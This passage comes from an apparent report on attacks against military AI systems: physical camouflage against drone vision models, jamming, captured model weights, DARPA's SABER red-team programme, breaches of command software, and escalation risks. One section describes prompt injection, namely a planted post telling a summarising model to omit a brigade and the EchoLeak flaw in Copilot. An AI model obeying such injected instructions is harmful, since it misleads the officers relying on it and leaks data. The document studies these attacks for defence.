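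Camouflage over the whole vehicle worked much better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested a 1:18 scale model with camouflage printed on matte film, at various distances and angles. The attack succeeded in 66 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the type of AI model. It had done better in simulation, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

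Full-size tests from the air are rarer, partly because they need aviation permits and staff. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from above. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. The drop varied widely with conditions. With a roof patch in sunlight, confidence in a parked white car fell to 29 percent of normal in a side street but only to 75 percent in a car park. Patches on the ground around a car worked better than roof patches in the digital test but worse on the real cars.

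*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats physical results from Du and colleagues, whom it cites, so the two papers are not separate field tests. Its digital results are new. The detector's average precision was 56 percent on clean pictures, 6 percent with an optimised roof patch and 20 percent with a random pattern. Most of the drop in that test came from simply covering part of the roof, so an army may get much of the benefit without calculating a pattern.

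### The tyres on Russian bombers

In autumn 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings and fuselages of its Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked the base with long-range drones and was starting to use cruise missiles that find their target by comparing the view from a forward-facing infrared camera with stored data.

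Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion in September 2024 that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treats this as American confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles, but her quoted words only describe how such models react. They include no evidence of Russian intentions and no test result.

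The tyres might also work against weapons that do not use a trained model. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that the tyres could break up an aircraft's heat pattern and so confuse missiles that match their sensor's view against a stored image. Ordinary software can do this matching without machine learning.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well the tyres work. DroneXL (2024) reports that Russia was still using them a year later, with up to 20 on each wing of Tu-95s at the Arctic base of Olenya. Their continued use is weak evidence that they work, because old tyres cost almost nothing. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not said whether they do. The tyres became widely known through Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025. The raid is a poor test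 of the tyres because human pilots steered many of the drones by video.

Moore argued mainly for faster retraining. If an army needs six months to retrain its model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users to be able to label new pictures themselves and have the model retrained.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

By June 2026, some Russian supply trucks had black-and-white stripes and swirling patterns, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, citing Radio Free Europe. At the time, Ukraine was sending more medium-range drones against Russian supply routes. A Russian blogger cited in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* says the paint is meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses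 AI on its final approach. James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, says the purpose is "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes work because they make trucks look unlike the images the model learned from. They are probably not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that anyone calculated them against a particular model. An enemy can paint trucks this way without seeing the model and, unlike with a backdoor trigger, without tampering with the training data.

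Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because the drone's owner can retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks. The stripes could then help the drone identify military trucks, since few civilian trucks have them. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) notes that human pilots still fly battlefield drones remotely, and that a pilot with a working video link could easily pick out a zebra-striped truck.

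None of these accounts gives the share of drones that missed a striped truck. Ukraine's defence ministry says its system can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to another Euromaidan Press article. The ministry has an interest in discouraging the Russians from painting more trucks, and its claim is about decoys, not paint. The field evidence so far shows that Russian troops take the drones' models seriously enough to repaint their vehicles, but not that the paint protects those vehicles.

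### Jamming, false positions and the move to on-board AI

Most small attack drones send video to a pilot and receive steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out the commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of noise to commands at the drone is therefore roughly:

*J*/*S* = (*P*_J / *P*_S) × (*d*_S / *d*_J)²

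*P*_J and *P*_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and *d*_J and *d*_S are their distances from the drone. If the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer beside the target, the noise it receives is 100 times as strong as the commands. The ratio rises as the drone approaches the target, so the link tends to fail just when the pilot is aiming.

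Satellite navigation is even easier to disrupt. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away, and these signals are extremely weak when they arrive. An enemy can drown them out (jamming) or broadcast imitations with slightly wrong timing (spoofing). Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond shifts a measured distance by that much. A receiver usually reports when jamming has made it lose its position, but spoofing makes it report a false one, so the drone may fly on in the wrong direction.

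A drone that runs its AI model on board can follow a target in its camera picture without a radio link. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War describe Ukraine's work on such drones as a response to Russian jamming. The drone stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves. The analysts say these drones could not yet tell targets apart without human help.

According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the range of target recognition has increased from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. The longer range lets a pilot hand control to the model before the jamming becomes too strong, but the model then flies the drone alone for longer. Some drones trail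 an optical fibre instead, which keeps the pilot in control but limits how far they can fly.

A drone that uses on-board AI for its final approach doesn't need a control link that the enemy could jam, but the pilot can no longer check the target, so paint or netting has to deceive only the model. An enemy could use a jammer to push the drone into this mode in front of targets it has prepared. The drone also carries the model's weights, so an enemy who recovers it can obtain them.

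### What a captured drone can reveal

According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, Ukrainian forces on the Pokrovsk front intercepted a Russian V2U, a strike drone that finds and selects targets by itself, in October 2025. An attack drone usually destroys its own computer when it explodes, but the computer may survive in attack drones that fail to explode, drones that run out of power, and reconnaissance drones that land behind enemy lines.

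If the enemy can read the weights on the device, it gains as much as it would by copying them from a server. In the linear example, knowing the weights let the attacker shift the score by 2 instead of 0.02. The device may also hold other secrets.

| On the device | Use to the enemy | Protection | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Calculating patterns and testing camouflage | Encryption | The processor needs unencrypted weights while it runs |
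| Target images, maps and flight records | Learning what the army is looking for and where the drone took off | Encryption, and deleting records that the drone no longer needs | Whatever the drone needs for its current flight |
| Digital keys | Posing as the drone or its ground station | A different key for each drone | The key works until the owner cancels it |
| Programs and firmware | Finding flaws in the rest of the fleet | Encryption and secure start-up | Flaws that the enemy can find by testing the working device |

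Encrypting a drone's model weights is easy, but hiding the key is harder because the drone has to start without anyone entering a password. It must therefore carry the key or receive it shortly before take-off. Designers can store the key in a protected part of the chip and tie it to secure start-up, so that the chip releases the key only after verifying each program's signature. Without this check, the enemy could start the drone with its own program and copy out the decrypted weights.

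Tamper detection protects against someone who opens the device and probes its circuits. Sensors detect a broken case, unexpected light or an abnormal voltage, and a small circuit erases the key. Erasing the key takes power, so either a battery must last as long as the drone might be in enemy hands, or the key must be stored in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A hard landing or a careless repair can also trigger the erasure and disable the owner's drone.

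These measures slow an enemy down but, like the enclaves described earlier, may not withstand a physical attack by a well-equipped laboratory. If the drone still works, an enemy may not need to open it. A technician can point its camera at a screen or scale models and record when it locks on. Testing a model this way is much slower than reading its weights, but no server limits the number of tests or records them.

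The protection also has to be proportionate to the drone's price. An army might reasonably fit tamper sensors to an expensive reconnaissance drone and leave them out of one that costs a few hundred dollars. For the cheaper drone, the army could assume that the enemy will read the model's weights, and could retrain the model often so that what the enemy learns from each capture goes out of date sooner. It should still give every drone its own key, because if the drones shared one, the capture of a single drone would compromise the whole fleet.

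### SABER, an attempt to measure the risk

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, runs a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA writes on its *SABER* page that researchers have known since 2014 that they can manipulate AI if they control its input. But they have usually tested such attacks in simulation or in far more controlled surroundings than a battlefield. DARPA concludes that the risks to systems in use "remain largely unknown".

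SABER is meant to close this gap with a permanent red team, a group that plays the enemy. Its programme manager, army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, presented the plan to possible contractors in March 2025. His briefing, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), lists eight places where an attacker could reach a battlefield system, including the scene itself, the sensors, the training database and the data feed to the finished model. The red team can combine physical deception, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare.

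An attack is in scope only if it affects the AI, so jamming that corrupts sensor data and causes the model to make errors counts, but jamming that only cuts a drone's radio link does not. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also excludes language models.

The plan has two nine-month exercises on systems that other teams have already built. In one, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has experiments after one, three, six and nine months. The first sets a baseline for the red team's effectiveness, *R*, and the goals for the other three are increases of 10, 20 and 40 percent over it. Bastian defines *R* as:

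*R* = 1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. For the drone, the slides give the failure rate as the measure under attack, but *R* would then fall as the attacks improved, so the intended measure is presumably the success rate.

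If the three weights are equal, an attack leaves the vehicle at 80 percent of its normal speed, and *T* and *C* are both 1, then *R* is about 1.07. A 40 percent increase would bring it to 1.5. The red team could reach 1.5 by slowing the vehicle to 40 percent of normal speed and reducing time and cost to 0.8, or by leaving the vehicle at 80 percent and reducing time and cost to 0.6. A higher *R* can therefore mean a quicker and cheaper attack rather than a more damaging one, so readers of any results will need the separate figures for speed, time and cost.

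DARPA has published no results so far, and the work is at an early stage. In February 2026 it awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million contract, according to BidPulsar. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* says the programme starts with four months of planning. If the schedule began with the February awards, the ground vehicle exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027. Some of the results may stay secret, because a list of attacks that work would also help an enemy.

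### Adversarial training and several types of sensor

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while it learns. For each training image, the computer first finds the small change δ that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image:

minimise over *w*: average of max *L*(*w*, *x* + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε

In the linear example, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against the worst case keeps that sum small, so the model relies on fewer, stronger features instead of thousands of faint ones.

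*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) applied the method to YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, using pictures of road traffic. Attacks on the detector's confidence that an object was present did more damage than attacks on the object's predicted label or position. Training the detector on confidence attacks also made it more robust than training it on the other two kinds.

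The extra computing is manageable for a small detector. If finding each worst-case change takes ten steps, an hour of training becomes about 11 hours. However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it mainly protects against the kinds of change the developers included. Stripes and tyres are large, visible changes, so adding pictures of striped trucks to the training data is a more direct defence. Developers can digitally add stripes to existing photographs until they have enough photographs of real striped trucks. Each retrained model then has to reach the drones as an update, which carries its own risks.

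Using several types of sensor helps because the enemy has to deceive all of them. A thermal camera can still see the heat of a truck's engine when paint confuses an ordinary camera. Suppose the ordinary camera misses 40 percent of striped trucks, the thermal camera misses 30 percent, each gives a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless objects, and their mistakes are independent. The drone's overall rates of misses and false alarms then depend on how it combines the two cameras' results.

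| Rule | Trucks missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report a truck if either camera detects one | 12 percent | About 10 percent |
| Report a truck only if both cameras detect one | 58 percent | 0.25 percent |

A reconnaissance drone can report a target when either camera detects it, because a person checks its reports. A drone that attacks without a pilot needs something closer to a rule that both cameras must agree, to avoid hitting a civilian bus, but then an enemy can hide a truck by deceiving either camera. The cameras' mistakes are also often not independent. A thick net can hide both a truck's shape and its heat, and the tyres on the bombers may affect both kinds of camera.

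A second camera also adds weight and cost, which matters more on a small drone than on a ground vehicle. SABER's ground vehicle may carry ordinary and thermal cameras, laser ranging, radar and satellite navigation, while its drone has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. If DARPA publishes the results, they could give a first indication of how much the extra sensors help against a red team in the field, but the vehicle and the drone differ in too many other ways to isolate the sensors' effect.

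## Attacks on command software, its data and its cloud

The boxes and labels that a reconnaissance drone draws usually go to a decision-support system at a headquarters. This software analyses data and recommends targets or actions to commanders. An enemy inside it can change what every unit using it believes about the battlefield, whereas an enemy who deceives one drone may hide one tank.

### How Maven turns feeds into a list of targets

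The best-known decision-support system is the US military's Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in finding objects in drone video, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and the data analysis company Palantir has reportedly become its main contractor. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel now use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

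A system of this kind gathers feeds, fuses them, ranks the possible targets and presents them to staff. Maven's feeds include satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and more than 150 others, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Fusing them means deciding which records describe the same object, since a radar track, a photograph and an intercepted call may all come from one missile launcher. A Pentagon official demonstrated how Maven turns a detected threat into a targeting workflow, weighs the available weapons and offers a commander options.

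Staff can also query Maven in ordinary language through a large language model. In April 2026 that model was Anthropic's Claude, but Newsmax reported that the arrangement was ending after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on Claude's use. Google, xAI and OpenAI were candidates to replace Anthropic.

The pace of the work affects how well people can check it. NDTV reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, and that humans still decided whether to fire. After three weeks, American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. At 500 a day, a new target comes up about every three minutes, so ten teams working around the clock would have almost half an hour for each. NDTV also describes a practice of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour, which would give one person working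 alone 3.6 seconds per object.

### What an attacker gains at each stage

An intruder can read, alter or cut off the data at any of the four stages.

| Stage | Reading | Altering | Cutting off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeds | Shows which places the army watches, and with what | Adds, moves or removes vehicles | Leaves gaps on the map that staff may take for empty ground |
| Fusion | Shows which units the army has identified | Merges two units into one, or splits one into several | Staff have to match reports by hand |
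| Ranking | Shows which units the army will strike next | Moves a real target down the list, or a harmless object up | Staff have to set priorities themselves |
| Presentation | Shows what commanders ask and which options they choose | Displays a wrong map or summary although the stored data are correct | Commanders go back to telephones and paper maps |

Reading is probably the most useful of these attacks over a long war, because the victim may never notice it. An enemy that sees the ranked list every morning can move the units at the top, but the victim may suspect a leak if those units always move just in time.

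A very small change can alter the ranking. Suppose the software scores each target by multiplying three numbers: the chance *p* that the identification is right, the military value *v* on a scale of 1 to 10, and the chance *r* that a weapon can hit the target before it moves.

score = *p* × *v* × *r*

With invented values, a missile launcher scores 0.8 × 10 × 0.6 = 4.8, a command post 0.7 × 8 × 0.7 = 3.9 and a fuel truck 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.4. If an intruder changes the time of the launcher's last sighting from five minutes ago to three hours ago, the software lowers *r* from 0.6 to 0.1 and the launcher's score falls to 0.8, below the fuel truck's. The launcher is still on the list with the correct photograph and label, but a busy officer who reads only the first page of a long list will not see it.

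### False data in a running system

False live data, unlike poisoned training data, does not change the model. It works immediately because even a sound model produces wrong results from wrong inputs. An attacker can replay yesterday's video, shift coordinates, change times or invent reports. Small errors are enough, since a time stamp that is five minutes wrong can put the reported position of a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour five kilometres out.

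Attackers can falsify some data feeds without breaking into them. In June 2021, the public tracking system for ships showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, where Russia bases its Black Sea Fleet. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa, as the naval analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News. Ships broadcast their own positions over this system, and a receiver cannot verify them. Any command software that displays the feed will also display the false positions.

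An army can have its own sensors sign their data, as developers sign a weights file. A signature does not help when the scene is false, because a drone that photographs an inflatable tank will sign a genuine picture of it. Plausibility checks catch clumsy forgeries, such as a tank that travels 300 kilometres in ten minutes. A careful forger will stay within what the vehicle could do, so the best remaining test is comparison with a different kind of sensor, which the Odesa webcams provided by accident.

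### Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

A language model receives its commands and the data it works on as one sequence of tokens, whereas a conventional program keeps them separate. The model has also learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a captured document.

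A headquarters might use a language model to summarise 300 intercepted messages and social media posts about a town. The enemy could plant a post containing an instruction for the model to leave out any mention of a certain brigade. If the model follows it, the summary will read well but omit the brigade. The enemy needs no password or access to the model's weights, but it has to guess that the headquarters will collect the post. It also doesn't see the summary, so it can hardly tell whether the attack worked.

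The danger increases when the model can take actions as well as write text. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant send internal data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. A military assistant that could search secret files and send messages would carry the same risk.

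Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. Filters catch only some attempts, so it is more reliable to limit what the model can do after an injection succeeds. A model that reads outside material should not also be able to send data out or change the target list. Its summaries should link to the original reports so that an officer can check them, though the officer may still not notice when a summary leaves out a brigade.

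### The breach of Cloud One

An intruder who controls the servers that run command software does not need to deceive any model. On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The platform combines services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle and runs scores of applications.

*Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship Cloud One platform*, a Reuters report published in The Times of Israel, relies on five anonymous sources. One of them said the intruders had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud platform that administrators use to create and stop servers, assign storage and control access. The source compared it to a universal remote that intruders could in theory use to check the condition of aircraft or track spare parts. Access to a control plane often lets an intruder copy a server's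 disk or shut the server down without breaking into the application on it. Reuters could not establish whether these hackers had done any of this.

Two of the hosted applications are directly relevant to command. Cloud-Based Command and Control collates air-defence radar and other feeds from across North America, and the Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Other applications handle pay, personnel records and maintenance.

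The discovery caused disruption. The Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Updates to applications already on the platform were blocked just as software companies were disclosing new serious flaws. The report does not make clear who blocked the updates. If the defenders did so to keep the intruders from spreading, they also left known flaws unpatched in everything else on the platform.

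A person whom the Associated Press (2026) describes only as familiar with the incident called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical system, and said the Pentagon had already dealt with the threat. One of Reuters' sources, by contrast, called a breach of Cloud One "a big deal". Both agencies spoke to people who were unwilling to be named, and the Air Force will not discuss the security of specific systems.

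Both accounts could be true. The intruders may have held very powerful access and done little with it, or little that anyone has found. But "did not impact" describes effects, and an intruder who only reads data causes none that the owner can see. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reports that Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also doubts that the harm was small, because logistics and personnel data are useful to an enemy.

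The length of time the intruders may have had is a reason for concern. The Associated Press dates the break-in to early 2026. Air Force technicians found it in October while working on an upgrade, according to TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack*. If both dates are right, the intruders went unnoticed for at least half a year. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former chief software officer, told DefenseScoop that detecting an intrusion like this should take minutes. He is not a neutral judge, since he resigned in 2021 and has criticised the service since for neglecting his security requirements, but half a year would be slow even by a much looser standard.

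The main contractor also changed during those months. Leidos told DefenseScoop that it took over from SAIC in May 2026, under a contract worth $454.9 million, while Reuters puts the change in 2025. If Leidos's date is right, the break-in probably happened under one contractor and came to light under another. A new contractor inherits its predecessor's accounts and settings, which makes it harder to tell the predecessor's changes from an intruder's.

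As of 4 December, it was still unclear who the attackers were and what they had accessed, according to DefenseScoop. Chaillan and Rajic both thought the attackers had probably not needed AI. Nobody has shown any effect on an AI system, on Cloud One or on anything connected to it. Nor has anyone shown that an AI system was affected by the breach of the unclassified analysis system that the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies share.

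### The US Army's memo on its battlefield platform

A break-in exposed Cloud One's weaknesses, but the US Army found serious weaknesses in its own new command system by looking for them. The system, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The arms company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, and said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

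On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, lists the main flaws:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or duties.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
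- It hosted outside firms' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk". In the memo, Chiulli also complained of a rush to add capabilities without real oversight (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

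These flaws make each other worse. If every user can open everything, a thief with one stolen tablet or password can read the whole battlefield picture. Without logs, nobody can tell which records the thief read or changed, so staff would have to distrust all of them. The counts of flaws are harder to interpret, because automated scanners report many that no attacker could use, and "more than 200 needing assessment" mainly means that nobody had yet assessed them.

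The Army and the two companies did not deny that the flaws had existed. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army and the developer to sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place". His statement is more modest than the headline of Collins's article, since a mitigation reduces a risk without necessarily removing it. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if that is true, the system could still be vulnerable, because much of the memo was about other firms' applications and about who could see what.

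Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a larger and apparently better-guarded system that reporters saw at an exercise that year at Fort Irwin, California. It had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Each application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before the Army admits it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. During one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Commanders had also made the vendors redesign the login, because troops in moving vehicles had to type long passwords in combat gloves. The old login was also a security problem, because soldiers under fire will bypass a login they cannot use.

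Army officers told Axios all this at an event the Army had arranged, and no independent retest of the flaws in the memo has appeared. The Army nevertheless gave Anduril a contract in October 2026, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, to extend NGC2 to more units, beginning with I Corps, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

### Viasat and Infamous Chisel

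The war in Ukraine has shown what hackers can do with a control system like Cloud One's. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network that Ukraine's armed forces and many civilians used. According to Viasat, the network's American owner, the hackers entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. They then sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, and the commands overwrote part of the modems' memory.

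Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection, and the German company Enercon lost remote access to 5,800 wind turbines. In May 2022 the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later explained that the army had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. The attack therefore had a limited military effect, although it did what its planners wanted.

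Infamous Chisel was malware that attacked the network through soldiers' tablets. In August 2023 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said it had stopped Russian military intelligence from using captured tablets to get into the Ukrainian army's battle management systems. Later that month, agencies from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of Infamous Chisel. The malware ran on Android devices and replaced a system program so that it would survive a restart. It looked for files that included data from Ukrainian military apps, sent them out through the anonymity network Tor, and scanned the local network for other devices.

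The agencies rated the malware's components as low to medium in sophistication and noted that its makers had done little to hide it. It didn't need to be sophisticated, because a captured tablet may still be logged in, and the army's servers then treat whoever is using it as an ordinary soldier. If every soldier can open everything, as in the NGC2 prototype, an attacker with one tablet can too. The SBU says it blocked the attempts in time, but outsiders cannot check this.

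### Why cyberattacks decided less in Ukraine than many expected

Many specialists expected cyberattacks to cripple Ukraine in the first days of a Russian invasion. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that destructive cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and had done negligible damage since. In his view, Russia's hackers seemed to be concentrating on espionage, but this had brought them little military benefit either. Missiles also destroy power stations more reliably than malware does. Ukraine had moved government data to clouds abroad and replaced lost connections with Starlink satellite terminals.

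Later attacks fit most of this judgement. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for several days. Illia Vitiuk of the SBU told Reuters that the hackers had been in its network since at least May and had erased thousands of virtual servers. He said the armed forces suffered little because they did not depend on consumer phones.

Espionage looks more valuable now than it did in 2022. In May 2025 agencies from the United States and allied countries reported that Russian military intelligence had tried to get into about 10,000 internet cameras, most of them in Ukraine. Many were near border crossings, railway stations and military sites, and the agencies thought it was trying to track aid deliveries. The false update at Quantum Systems in 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because it grounded the German armed forces' drones from that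 company without reaching any of them.

Ukraine's experience is only partly reassuring about AI command software. Ukraine did well because it had landlines, foreign clouds and several other ways to communicate. An army that moves 100,000 users onto one system and retires up to ten others loses some of that protection, though it also has fewer systems to patch and monitor. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how well the army guards the one system and whether its staff can still work without it.

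### Could corrupted data start or widen a war?

The argument that these attacks could escalate a conflict begins with an attacker putting false data into a warning or targeting system. Staff believe the data because the system has usually been right, and leaders have too little time to check. Their forces then strike a target they would otherwise have left alone, and the other side retaliates against what looks like a deliberate attack. In the worst case, a state wrongly believes nuclear missiles are on their way and launches its own.

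In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. According to the US government, the planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office but got its location wrong. People reviewed the target, but the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. The bombing led to violent protests and a serious diplomatic crisis, but not to war. An attacker able to alter such a database could cause the same kind of mistake deliberately.

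Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms too. In November 1979, exercise data entered the live computers of the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would begin a war with so few. In both cases, human judgement or an independent source was enough to catch the error. But these were accidents, and an attacker who had studied them would fake more than five missiles and try to corrupt the second source as well.

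A short calculation shows how much depends on that second source. Let π be the chance that a given hour brings a real attack, *d* the chance that a sensor detects one, and *f* the chance that the sensor gives a false alarm in an hour without an attack. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is:

*P* = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

For two independent sensors, *d*² and *f*² replace *d* and *f*. The table uses invented values of 99 percent for *d* and 1 in 1,000 for *f*.

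| Situation | One sensor raises the alarm | Two independent sensors do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day, π = 1 in 100,000 | About 1 percent | 91 percent |
| Severe crisis, π = 1 in 1,000 | About 50 percent | 99.9 percent |

The same false alarm is much more believable in a crisis, which is also when an enemy has most reason to cause one. The right-hand column holds only if the sensors are independent. If the data from both pass through one computer, an intruder there can raise both alarms together, and the second adds almost no evidence. Staff would then be 91 percent sure when they should be about 1 percent sure. A decision-support system with 150 feeds therefore doesn't have 150 independent sources, because all of them go through the same fusion software and perhaps the same cloud.

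Discovering an intruder could also be dangerous, even if the intruder has changed nothing. James Acton argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that many command and warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a state may mistake spying on one for preparations to attack the other. Cloud One hosts an application that collates North American radar data, so a breach there could plausibly be misread in this way, although the hackers are not reported to have accessed that application. Officials could take weeks to investigate because the breach came to light in peacetime, but in a crisis they might have had only hours.

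Human control is the usual safeguard proposed against all these risks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out an automatic launch, but the person deciding could still have incorrect information. How well a person can check the system depends on their time, training and access to outside evidence. An officer with half an hour and a separate radar picture can catch a false target, but one with 3.6 seconds and only the system's own summary will mostly approve what is on the screen.

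Together, these safeguards make a nuclear war caused by falsified data unlikely, because an attacker would have to deceive several separate systems and the people who compare them. A mistaken conventional strike is considerably more likely, because one wrong entry can cause it if no reviewer catches the error, as the Belgrade bombing showed. No public evidence shows that a cyberattack has caused either.

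Manual fallback helps in both cases, because staff who can work without the software can switch it off when they distrust it. Axios reports that at Fort Irwin some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 when connections failed, and others had kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. Even after soldiers have learned to use the tablets, the Army would do well to practise regularly with whiteboards, since a headquarters used to handling 500 targets a day by computer will handle far fewer by hand and needs to know beforehand which ones to drop.

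## Why security has to cover the whole supply chain, and what the rules require

Several of the intrusions described so far began at a supplier. The false update for the Vector drone came from its manufacturer's server, and the theft of passwords from LiteLLM's users began at the company that maintains a security scanner. An armed force cannot guard other firms' computers itself, so it relies on contracts that require those firms to do it.

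### Forty suppliers at 2 percent

Suppose the reconnaissance drone depends on 40 suppliers, and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in any year. Both figures are invented. If the breaches are independent, the formula for repeated attacks gives the chance that at least one supplier is breached:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55 percent

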